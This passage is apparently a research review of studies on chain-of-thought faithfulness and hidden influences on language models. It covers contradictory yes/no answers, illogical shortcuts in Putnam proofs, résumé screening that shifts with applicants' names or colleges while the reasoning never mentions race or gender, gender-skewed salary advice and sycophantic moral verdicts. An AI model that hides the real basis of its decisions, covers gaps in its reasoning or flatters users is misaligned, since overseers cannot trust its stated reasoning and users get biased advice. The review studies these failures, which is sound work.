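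The resampling check and the geographic control do not help to choose between these explanations, because they test for luck and ambiguity. Another of the study's tests, which let models answer "N/A" if neither Yes nor No was clearly right, does not help either, because it tests whether the contradictions arise from forcing a choice. With that option, the contradiction rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76% for Haiku 3.5 and from 0.49% to 0.06% for ChatGPT-4o. It hardly changed for GPT-4o-mini, at 12.81%, and rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Forced choice explains a good part of the effect in some models and very little in others.

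Cases where models switch arguments while keeping the facts the same are more relevant. Among eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs each, a median of 18% of pairs showed a switched argument and no altered facts. The researchers say that recall cannot explain these cases. That would be true if the labels were correct, but the 18% figure depends on the least reliable of the classifier's three categories. The classifier found only altered facts in a median of 52% of pairs, and recall remains a serious possible explanation for those.

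The researchers also recorded Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it read each question and before it wrote any reasoning. They then trained linear probes, simple formulas that take a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict how often the model said Yes in each group of questions. They tested each probe on a property, such as book length, that they had left out of its training data. The best probe accounted for about 67% of the variation between groups in how often the model said Yes.

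So the model's state before it reasons contains information about which way it will tend to answer. This fits the view that the leaning came first, but it also fits the recall explanation. The probe predicts the model's tendency on a kind of question, not its answer to a particular one, and that tendency would also be predictable if that kind of question tended to bring up misleading facts. The test may also be easier than it sounds. When the researchers held out the latitudes of US counties, for example, the training data still included those of US cities. They also chose the best probe after trying many layers and positions in the prompt.

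A stronger experiment would be to change the internal state and check whether the answers change with it. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest this as a next step but did not do it. They cite work by Cox that went further on other questions. Cox used probes to predict models' answers before the explanation began, and also induced models to change their answers. The models then fabricated facts to support the new answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that a model has settled on before its reasoning.

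Post hoc reasoning also occurs outside factual comparisons. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues studied analytical and commonsense problems, on which step-by-step reasoning often improves accuracy little or not at all. They found that instruction-tuned models and reasoning models often used such reasoning post hoc, while models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning relied on it heavily. This makes it plausible that models commit to an answer before reasoning about the paired questions, but it does not show that they commit to a leaning towards Yes or No. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their evidence on this point as preliminary, which seems right.

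### What the leaning might be, and newer models

A model's answers could lean towards a particular word, towards agreeing with the question, or towards whichever option comes first. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a tendency to agree and instead found a tendency to say "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with yes and no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. The study used models that were already a generation old.

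A general preference for "no" cannot by itself explain the contradictory answers to the paired questions, because models answer yes to both questions in some pairs and no to both in others. Which answer a model favours depends on the property and the comparison. The prompt always listed Yes before No, so the results cannot separate a preference for a word from a preference for its position in the list.

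The paired-question results cover models available by mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a direct rerun on 2026 models. The closest recent work is on moral judgements. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) follows up a finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that models too often give the same yes-or-no answer when asked whether they approve of a course of action and, separately, whether they oppose it. The new study ran 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas. It varied features of the question independently and used several logically equivalent wordings to separate a stable bias from the effects of any one phrasing.

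Bias from the form of the response was widespread, but its make-up differed between models, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface features. Frontier models therefore still give contradictory yes-or-no answers. The study does not show whether their reasoning mentions the cause of the contradictions, or how often they contradict themselves about facts, where the rates were already low in 2025.

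### Illogical shortcuts in mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for a different kind of omission, in which a model covers a gap in its reasoning instead of acknowledging it. They used 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, and examined only solutions with the right final answer. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive integer $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. It tried a single example for $n = 2$, which failed, then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only $n = 1$ works. After manual review, the researchers found such shortcuts in 18.8% of the model's correct solutions when it answered without thinking and 4.4% when it used thinking. DeepSeek and Alibaba models showed the same difference at lower rates. The researchers also had the non-thinking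 version of Claude judge its own solutions in separate conversations, to test whether it could recognise the flaw. It flagged a step as clearly illogical in all 13 solutions with a confirmed shortcut, but also in 40 of the other 56, so this is weak evidence that it knew it was taking shortcuts. No detail of the prompt is known to have shifted these answers, so they are evidence about incomplete reasoning more than about hidden influences.

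## Screening job applicants who differ only in name or college

When a model contradicts itself about a river and a salt flat, researchers can tell only that something unstated affected the answer. In a hiring test, they can identify the influence because they choose which detail to change. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same résumé twice for an IT job at Meta with 20 interview slots and more than 200 applicants. The applicant was Tamika Williams (she/her) in one version and Todd Baker (he/him) in the other.

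The model chose to interview Williams because about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and a record of leadership outweighed "some format issues". It rejected Baker for an outdated résumé format and a career spent mostly in government and the military. Both traces had listed the same main strengths and both weaknesses, and neither mentioned race or gender.

### Adding a company name and a culture page

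Karvonen and Marks wanted to know whether instructions that remove bias in simple tests still work in realistic ones. They took about 120 real IT résumés from earlier work by Veldanda and colleagues, and changed the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a sterner warning, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, that rules out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them
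- an instruction to look for hidden assumptions and for requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups
- a long statement of fairness principles, which warns against favouring anyone by race in either direction.

The realistic prompts also named an employer (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and quoted its public careers page. Some added a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

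The table shows results for models that answered only Yes or No, averaged over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black applicants minus the rate for White applicants, in percentage points.

| Model | Interviewed, simple prompt | Gap | Interviewed, Meta prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 |
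| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 2.0 | 40% | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 54% | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 |

Whenever the added context produced a bias, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gender gaps were usually smaller. GPT-4o already favoured women by about 4 points in the simple setting. Results also varied with the instruction. Mistral's racial gap ranged from 4 to 15 points, and Gemini still had an 11-point gap under the long statement of principles.

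Every condition in the published tables includes an anti-bias instruction, so the tables can't show whether the instructions contributed to the bias. The third instruction might have, because it prompts the model to think about which groups a requirement would exclude.

The Meta prompt also made every model stricter, which probably left more applicants close to the borderline, where a name has the most effect. The bias is still real, because employers who use screening software usually interview only a small share of applicants. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had the opposite problem because most of its nine open-weight models shortlisted every candidate, which left no disparity to measure.

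### Written reasoning removed the bias, then a selectivity rule restored it

Karvonen and Marks next asked models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before deciding. They found no measurable racial bias with Meta's text still in the prompt, but the bias returned when they added the top-10% rule.

Claude's results do not give a clean comparison, because the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for the Yes/No test and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the tests with reasoning. They used the same Gemini and GPT-4o models throughout:

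| Prompt, always with Meta's text | Gemini 2.5 Flash: interviewed | Gap | GPT-4o: interviewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No only | 49% | 8.4 | 59% | 6.6 |
| Short reasoning first | 87% | 0.1 | 80% | 3.8 |
| Short reasoning and top-10% rule | 47% | 7.4 | 20% | 4.6 |

Gemini's gap disappeared when it selected almost everyone for an interview, and returned when the selectivity rule made it strict again. GPT-4o favoured Black applicants by 3 to 5 points under all four instructions, even with written reasoning.

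A rough calculation suggests that leniency explains only part of Gemini's result. In the Yes/No test, a Black name multiplied the odds of an interview by about 1.4. If that factor had stayed constant, the gap at an 87% interview rate would have been almost 4 points, but it was only 0.1. The calculation treats all résumés alike, though, and the expected gap would be smaller if most of them were clearly good enough. Reasoning may have made Gemini fairer as well as more lenient, but this experiment can't separate the two effects.

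*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) gives another reason not to treat written reasoning as a remedy. Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models with and without a request for a two- or three-sentence rationale. In head-to-head comparisons, the difference between the best- and worst-treated groups was slightly larger on average with the request, at 7.2 points rather than 6.5. Some models improved and others got worse, and no overall trend was statistically significant.

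### No mention of race or gender

Karvonen and Marks then checked the reasoning from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-4o in the conditions where decisions showed a significant bias. They searched for keywords by hand and had GPT-4o review the text. With both methods, they found no cases in which a model gave race or gender as a reason.

The researchers also examined Claude Sonnet 4 with its trained reasoning switched on, because one or two sentences leave little room for a full account. The model selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés the decision changed with the applicant's identity, and the model never acknowledged a demographic factor in its reasoning. The Williams and Baker traces come from this model.

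The paper does not report how often Claude reversed its decision on an unchanged résumé, so some of the 63 flips may be due to chance. Even if the name caused all of them, finding no acknowledgements in 63 cases is compatible with a true acknowledgement rate of up to about 5%. Still, the interview rates clearly showed a bias that nobody would have learned about from reading the traces. Researchers disagree about whether that makes the reasoning unfaithful.

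Karvonen and Marks suggest that résumé screening makes such omissions easy, because a model doesn't need written steps to reach its decision. They also looked inside the models and found that, when a model reasoned before deciding, features related to race and gender were easier to detect by tracing back from its later layers than from its final output. That might mean the model represents these factors but leaves them out of its text. The researchers call this work exploratory and warn that it involved few models and many analysis choices.

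### Colleges as a signal of race

Many employers remove names before screening, so Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised résumés. They added one line describing the applicant as an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either historically Black (Howard in Washington or Morehouse in Atlanta) or predominantly White (Georgetown in Washington or Emory in Atlanta).

All four open-weight models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges when the prompt included Meta's text. The average gap was 7.6 points for both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, and between 2 and 3 points for the other two.

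The researchers acknowledge that the colleges may differ in more than race. Pairing them by city controls for region but not for prestige or academic focus. A simple preference for prestige probably can't explain the direction of the effect, because Georgetown and Emory usually place higher in US rankings, but the model could be responding to some other association.

According to the paper's abstract, the college bias is also invisible in the reasoning. But the college results come from the open-weight models, and the researchers checked the reasoning only of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. The evidence for unacknowledged bias is therefore much stronger for names than for colleges.

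### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

To test whether race itself was responsible, Karvonen and Marks changed the model instead of the résumé. A model's layers compute lists of numbers called activations. Some concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these activations, and moving the activations along one of these directions makes the concept stronger or weaker.

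The researchers found the directions for race and gender using the synthetic decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had written, not the résumés. At each layer they averaged the activations for texts about one group, $\mathbf{r}_{+}$, and for texts about the other, $\mathbf{r}_{-}$. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each component by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction $\mathbf{u}$. They then calculated the neutral midpoint between the two groups along it:

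$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle \mathbf{r}_{+}, \mathbf{u}\rangle + \langle \mathbf{r}_{-}, \mathbf{u}\rangle\right)$$

Here $\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}\rangle$ measures how far an activation $\mathbf{v}$ extends along the direction. While the model read a résumé, the edit moved every activation to the midpoint for both race and gender:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race, gender}\}} \left(\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}_d\rangle - b_d\right)\mathbf{u}_d$$

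Suppose the two racial groups average 4 and 2 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 3. The edit moves an activation at 3.8 back by 0.8 and one at 2.3 forward by 0.7. Both end up at 3, and the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. In early trials, the simpler edit of setting the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the average racial gap in the Meta setting to less than 1 point for all four open-weight models, including Mistral, whose gap had been 11.6 points. Mistral's gender gap fell from 6.8 points to 2.4. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, three models lost about 1 point or less and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

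The edit provides causal evidence because the text of the résumés stayed the same. Removing a race direction learned from unrelated scenarios also removed most of the college effect. For Gemma-3 12B, a gap of 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges became a gap of about 2 points against them. The edit should have made little difference if models had favoured some names for their rarity, or some colleges for their academic focus.

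However, the edit was not perfectly selective. It raised Gemma-3 12B's interview rate in the Meta setting from 54% to 67%. The paper attributes such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but the model had previously interviewed 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants, and equal treatment alone would not raise both groups above 59%. The edited directions probably also carry other information. A control that edited unrelated directions by a similar amount would show how much of the effect is specific to race and gender.

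The method also requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not apply it to Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o. The strongest causal evidence and the check of the reasoning therefore come from different models. For the closed models, the evidence that race and gender mattered comes from swapping the names.

### Other audits disagree about who benefits

Earlier audits had found a similar bias. In the 70 scenarios used by Tamkin and colleagues, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effect was much smaller when only a name signalled race. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, removed most of the bias. But the scenarios were paragraph-long descriptions, and the researchers cautioned that longer documents such as résumés might give different results.

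Gaebler and colleagues gave eight models a job description, a résumé and an interview transcript for each teaching applicant. The models generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. In follow-up tests, GPT-3.5 still rated them higher when instructed to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance.

Larger studies from 2026 show that the direction of the bias depends on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by at most 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

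These gaps are much smaller than those in the Meta tests, even though the postings named large companies. Gao and colleagues' prompts contained no culture text or selectivity rule. A company name alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce a large bias, although the two studies also used different models.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) looked for the source of bias in models' hiring choices by comparing models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. Across 177 occupations, aligned models choosing between otherwise identical candidates chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than nondisabled ones. In ten matched pairs of models, alignment raised the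 advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold.

Alignment clearly matters, but much of that increase came from the models starting to respond to the résumé at all. Before alignment, they barely responded to qualifications either, and a model that picks almost at random can't show much bias of any kind. Alignment multiplied the weight on each qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to qualifications, being female or Black gained only about 10% to 50% in importance, and disability lost importance.

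Tan and colleagues found a different pattern in Singapore, where models tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men and ranked Indian and Malay applicants lowest. The researchers had removed names from résumés for real local job listings and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular groups. An activity such as a robotics club might be relevant to some jobs, but in a separate test, four models most often preferred the résumé listing a Chinese language, even when only the stated language differed.

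Chen and Xiao kept the languages on Australian résumés identical and changed only the other personal details. The changes had almost no effect on suitability scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. They also showed how a test can create the appearance of bias. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, the models appeared to select minority candidates only 39% as often as Anglo ones. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of comparisons a tie. Forced-choice results such as those of Wang and colleagues therefore call for caution, although Wang and colleagues randomised and controlled for résumé order. Karvonen and Marks avoided the problem by having models judge each résumé separately.

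Some audits find no significant effect of applicants' names. Young and Matthews describe a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants affected the results about as much as who the applicants were.

Few of these studies examined explanations:

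| Study | Who the models tended to favour | Treatment of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Women, non-binary and non-White people, and younger people | Tried reasoning aloud as a remedy, but measured only decisions |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Women and minority applicants | Collected written summaries, but analysed the ratings |
| Karvonen and Marks | Black and female applicants | Searched the reasoning for race and gender |
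| Gao and colleagues | White and male names in one 2023 model, Black and female names or neither in most later ones | Required one-word answers and suppressed reasoning |
| Wang and colleagues | Women and Black candidates, but not disabled ones | Examined internal representations, not written reasons |
| Tan and colleagues | Chinese and Caucasian men | Measured how asking for a rationale changed outcomes |
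| Chen and Xiao | No clear group once ties were allowed | Analysed verdicts and scores |

Together, the audits are good evidence that demographic details can affect hiring decisions, in directions that vary with the model, the country and the test. Almost all the evidence that models leave those details out of their reasoning comes from Karvonen and Marks. The rest comes from an automated search that Arcuschin and colleagues later ran on the same résumés.

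### How realistic the tests are

Karvonen and Marks concede that their prompts lacked a detailed job description. The prompt mentioned "mid-level information technology roles" but said far more about company culture than about the work. Without clear requirements to check, a model may rely on vague impressions, which could enlarge the effect of a name. Gaebler and colleagues included the job requirements and still found demographic bias, as did Tan and colleagues, who used full local listings. Thin job descriptions therefore can't fully explain the bias in hiring tests, though they may have affected its size. Nobody in these studies checked the reasoning of models that had a full job description.

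*PopResume* (2026) objects that inserting demographic details by hand breaks their natural connection with the rest of a résumé. In real applications, race and gender are related to people's schools, jobs and neighbourhoods, so an experiment that holds those constant can't estimate the total disparity an employer would see. But breaking the connection does let researchers attribute a change in the decision to the name.

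The models may also have been imitating the employer. A model trained on public writing might predict that Meta's recruiters favour diversity and answer accordingly, without any general preference of its own. Karvonen and Marks tested part of this idea by deleting the section of Meta's text on diversity and accessibility, and biases of similar size remained. They also found bias in the same direction when the employer was Palantir and the job was in Texas. This second test is weaker than it seems, because Palantir also asks for "a wide range of backgrounds, perspectives, and lived experiences" in its text.

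Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of job postings. They had six small models rate how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates whose race the prompt stated. When the posting used inclusive language, Black candidates averaged 8.45 out of 10 and White candidates 7.16. When it used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", the averages fell to 6.25 for Black candidates and 6.16 for White candidates. The researchers call this a penalty for non-White candidates, whose ratings did fall more, but White candidates still had the lowest average.

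So the employer's language can nearly eliminate the lean, which gives the imitation theory some support. But the exclusionary wording did not reverse the lean, though full imitation of such an employer might have. GPT-3.5's lean also persisted when Gaebler and colleagues replaced their diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. A better test would use the same culture text with invented company names, and with real companies that a model predicts would lean the other way. Even if imitation is the cause, the reasoning still omitted it.

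The last objection is that this case may be less useful for understanding oversight than it appears. Karvonen and Marks present race and gender bias as a problem that developers have worked hard to remove, which would make it a good model for other unwanted behaviour that survives training. But developers may have worked mainly against bias in favour of White men, which has drawn more public criticism. A modest bias the other way could then be a side effect they had little reason to correct, or even a margin of safety. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic similarly suggested that training against racism and sexism might have overgeneralised. They offered tools to adjust positive discrimination but took no position on how much to allow.

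This objection weakens the comparison with behaviour that developers are determined to eliminate. It has less force against the hiring result, because two of the four instructions explicitly told the models not to favour disadvantaged groups. With Meta's text in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 still selected Black applicants for interviews more often than White applicants with the same résumés, by 7 percentage points under one of those instructions and 10 under the other.

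## Advice that changes with the asker's identity or the question's wording

Advice is harder to compare than hiring decisions because it usually runs to several paragraphs, and two people can get different advice without either of them getting bad advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked models for help with job negotiations on behalf of women and men in otherwise identical circumstances. Women received 80% of the suggestions to negotiate for childcare support, and men received 89% of those about client engagement. Either suggestion could be sensible, so nobody would notice the pattern from a single reply.

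With no correct answer to check against, researchers have to reduce each reply to something they can compare, such as a dollar figure, a verdict or a stance. Most show only that this outcome shifts when the asker's identity or the question's wording changes. A shift alone is not evidence of an unacknowledged influence, because the model may have cited the changed detail as a reason.

### Reducing a reply to something countable

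In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told models to reply with only a dollar amount. This makes replies easy to compare but leaves no explanation to examine. Many studies of advice involve the same trade-off.

Born and colleagues first let models write freely. They extracted 139,151 mentions of employment terms from 6,000 replies, then grouped them using automatic clustering and manual checks. Even accurate counts are easy to misread. For example, 80% of childcare suggestions went to women, but that doesn't mean 80% of women got one. A term that came up only ten times could have the same split.

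More often, a second language model reads the replies and labels them. Suppose it labels 83% of replies correctly, whichever verdict they contain. That is the minimum accuracy, judged against human annotators, that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, report for their automatic scorers. If mistakes are equally common for both versions of the prompt, then:

$$\text{measured shift} = (0.83 - 0.17) \times \text{true shift}$$

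A true shift of 10 points would appear as 6.6 points, and two replies with the same verdict would get different labels about 28% of the time. Random misreading therefore makes a consistent lean look smaller and flips look more common. Comparing the number of flips with the number between repeated answers to an unchanged prompt corrects for the extra flips, as long as the same model labels both sets.

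Labelling mistakes that depend on the edited detail are worse because they can make the advice appear to shift when it hasn't. For example, a labelling model might label the same vague sentence differently when the prompt says the patient is a woman. Hiding the prompt from the labelling model helps, although the reply may repeat the detail.

Researchers can also miss a difference between answers by measuring the wrong feature. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to positively and negatively worded medical questions. On general measures, such as overlap in citations and similarity of wording, these answers were almost as similar as repeated answers to the same question. But two answers can cite the same trials and draw opposite conclusions, and a difference did appear when a judge model recorded whether each answer described the treatment's effect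 as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

Some labels depend on a debatable judgement. ELEPHANT's scorers check whether a reply validates the user's feelings, hedges, or accepts the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this counts warmth as sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and lets deliberately cold replies pass. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT work, also used a model to decide whether free-form replies blamed the user. It instructed the model to count any acknowledgement of wrongdoing as blame, so that unclear cases would lower the estimate of sycophancy.

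### Lower salaries for women

Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four models what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver, in one of five fields. The user mentioned being male or female, belonging to one of four ethnic groups, or being an expatriate, migrant or refugee. The models answered each version 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men, and mostly lower salaries for refugees.

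The same researchers also gave models an identity and had them take a multiple-choice knowledge test. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, and 2 remained so after correction. A model can therefore look neutral on a standard benchmark and still give different advice to different people.

Stating "I am a female" in a salary question is slightly unnatural, so Born and colleagues used first names and pronouns in their second study. They put 20,000 queries to each of four models. All four recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594.

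The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They more often gave high priority to remote work and parental leave when the candidate was a woman, and to stock options and relocation assistance when the candidate was a man. The researchers had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each item with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The correlation between these ratings and the gender differences in the models' rankings had a magnitude of 0.71.

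Neither team reports checking whether the models acknowledged gender. In Sorokovikova's test, the replies contained only a number. Born's open-ended replies could have mentioned gender, perhaps by warning a woman about pay discrimination, but the analysis covered the salaries and terms, not the reasons. These results are good evidence that the advice shifted, but they don't show that the models hid the cause.

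### Typos, capital letters and worried patients

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style of a patient's message changes a model's medical advice. The researchers made nine kinds of edit to 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. Some changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone uncertain or colourful. Others only added typos, extra spaces or capital letters.

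Four models, including GPT-4, answered each message three times. A small model, Llama-3-8B, then recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, told them to see a clinician, or allocated a clinical resource. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice changed after an edit than between repeated answers to the original message.

| Edit | Managing at home | Seeing a clinician |
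|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 |

The largest effects are the hardest to interpret. Llama-3-8B wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, labelled the replies, and was one of the four models tested. The colourful cancer messages were also about 15% longer than the originals. Gourabathina and colleagues checked the edits and labels by hand, but a clinician may still learn something about the patient from a dramatic or hesitant message. Capital letters and extra spaces add no medical information, so their smaller effects are more convincing evidence of an unwanted influence.

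The researchers also found more changes towards less care, such as telling a patient to stay at home after advising otherwise. That measure counts changes in only one direction, so it can rise even if just as many replies move towards more care. Overall accuracy on these cases did not change. The researchers say they aimed to show that the advice changes, not that a given edit reliably pushes it one way. They did not measure whether the models mentioned tone or formatting as a reason.

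Yun and colleagues gave eight models the same abstracts of clinical trials and asked, for example, both whether a treatment was safe for a condition and whether it was dangerous. Across 6,614 pairs of questions, the two answers agreed about the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, so wording accounted for about 4 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement.

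That gap doesn't establish that models tell people what they seem to expect, because the baseline repeated only the positive questions. Agreement would also fall if negative questions produced more varied answers. Yun and colleagues asked for a rationale with every answer, but they compared the rationales' conclusions and sources without checking whether the rationales mentioned the effect of the wording.

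### Moral advice that favours "no" or doing nothing

Moral advice from language models can change with the wording of a question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to the preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Models endorsed inaction over action more strongly than people did. A second study, with 490 people, replicated this result and found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not show. Rephrasing the question could therefore reverse a model's advice even when the physical action stayed the same.

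Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test of the preference for inaction. In one of their dilemmas, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering:

| Question | What "no" means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend euthanise the deer? | Don't ask the friend to act | The deer keeps suffering |
| Will you stop your friend from euthanising the deer? | Don't interfere | The deer dies quickly |

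A model whose answers depend only on the outcome should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Across 218 dilemmas, the share on which a model answered no to both ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3 12B. Lee and colleagues chose these dilemmas because different moral theories conflict on them. The average across eight models was about 30% on this set but 17% on a random sample from the full pool, so the higher figure does not describe moral questions in general.

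"No" means inaction in both of Lee's questions. A model that favours the word "no" would therefore get the same score as one that favours inaction, and Cheung's second study suggests that both tendencies exist.

A double "no" might also reflect a moral principle. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone might refuse both to order the deer's death and to overrule a friend. If the model's reasoning included that principle, it would at least contain a reason for answering both questions the same way. Lee and colleagues scored the answers and did not test this. They found that prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced double "no" answers but sometimes increased double "yes" answers.

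### The same quarrel told from each side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel normally tell only their own side. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, all cases where the community had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) quotes one pair, in which a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while in the other version the mother asks about her much-needed night out with colleagues.

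The models answered only whether the user was at fault. On average, the 11 models found both people in a pair not at fault, each when telling their own side as the user, in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

Cheng and colleagues interpret this as affirming whichever side the user takes. But a lenient model would also often clear both sides. If it cleared 70% of users at random, it would clear both tellers in 49% of pairs. The researchers tried to reduce the effect by rewriting the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer part of the quarrel. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and stayed at about two-thirds for two Llama models. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from leniency or the slant of each story, rather than from the user being the one who tells it.

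The two stories may also contain different facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, so poor rewriting explains part of the effect but not most of it.

Newer models still clear both tellers. Klem and Peters tested four models on 1,000 pairs, through both consumer apps and developer interfaces. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both tellers in 82.3% of pairs through the developer interface but 43.0% in the app, while ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app. Researchers mostly test models through developer interfaces, so their results may not describe the advice that ordinary users get.

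Both teams asked for a verdict without an explanation, so the replies could not show whether the models would acknowledge the teller's influence. Wang also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, and found a rate of 49%, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. The traces suggested that behaviour can differ even when the verdicts are identical, but Wang's published summary gives no acknowledgement rate. Measuring one would first require a definition of acknowledgement. When a model is given only one story, its reply cannot be expected to mention that it would also clear the other person, but it could mention that the verdict is based on one side's account.

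### When the detail is a good reason

Users need some of these changes in advice. For example, a patient's age matters to many medical decisions. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo's recommended salary differed by about $23,000 on average depending on whether the employee or the employer was asking. That is reasonable, because employees want to open high and employers low.

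Gender is a harder case in negotiation advice. Born and colleagues consider whether the models are predicting what women and men prefer on average. They argue that applying even an accurate group average to someone who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination. Average preferences are also a weaker justification for varying salary advice than for varying advice about benefits. If women value flexible hours more on average, that might be a reason to mention flexible hours to a woman, but it isn't an obvious reason to advise her to ask for less money.

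An experiment could test this defence by stating the facts that gender might be standing in for. For example, both versions of the prompt could say that the candidate has no children and cares most about pay. If the gap disappeared, the model had probably been guessing at preferences, but if it remained, that explanation would fail. Born and colleagues gave no information about family or preferences, so their results show what models assume by default but not whether this explanation is right.

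Researchers can also remove cases in which the detail should matter. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer before they swapped patients' genders. Including some cases in which the detail should matter is useful too. For example, a test of age could include a decision that ought to depend on it. If a model ignores age even there, ignoring it elsewhere doesn't show good judgement.

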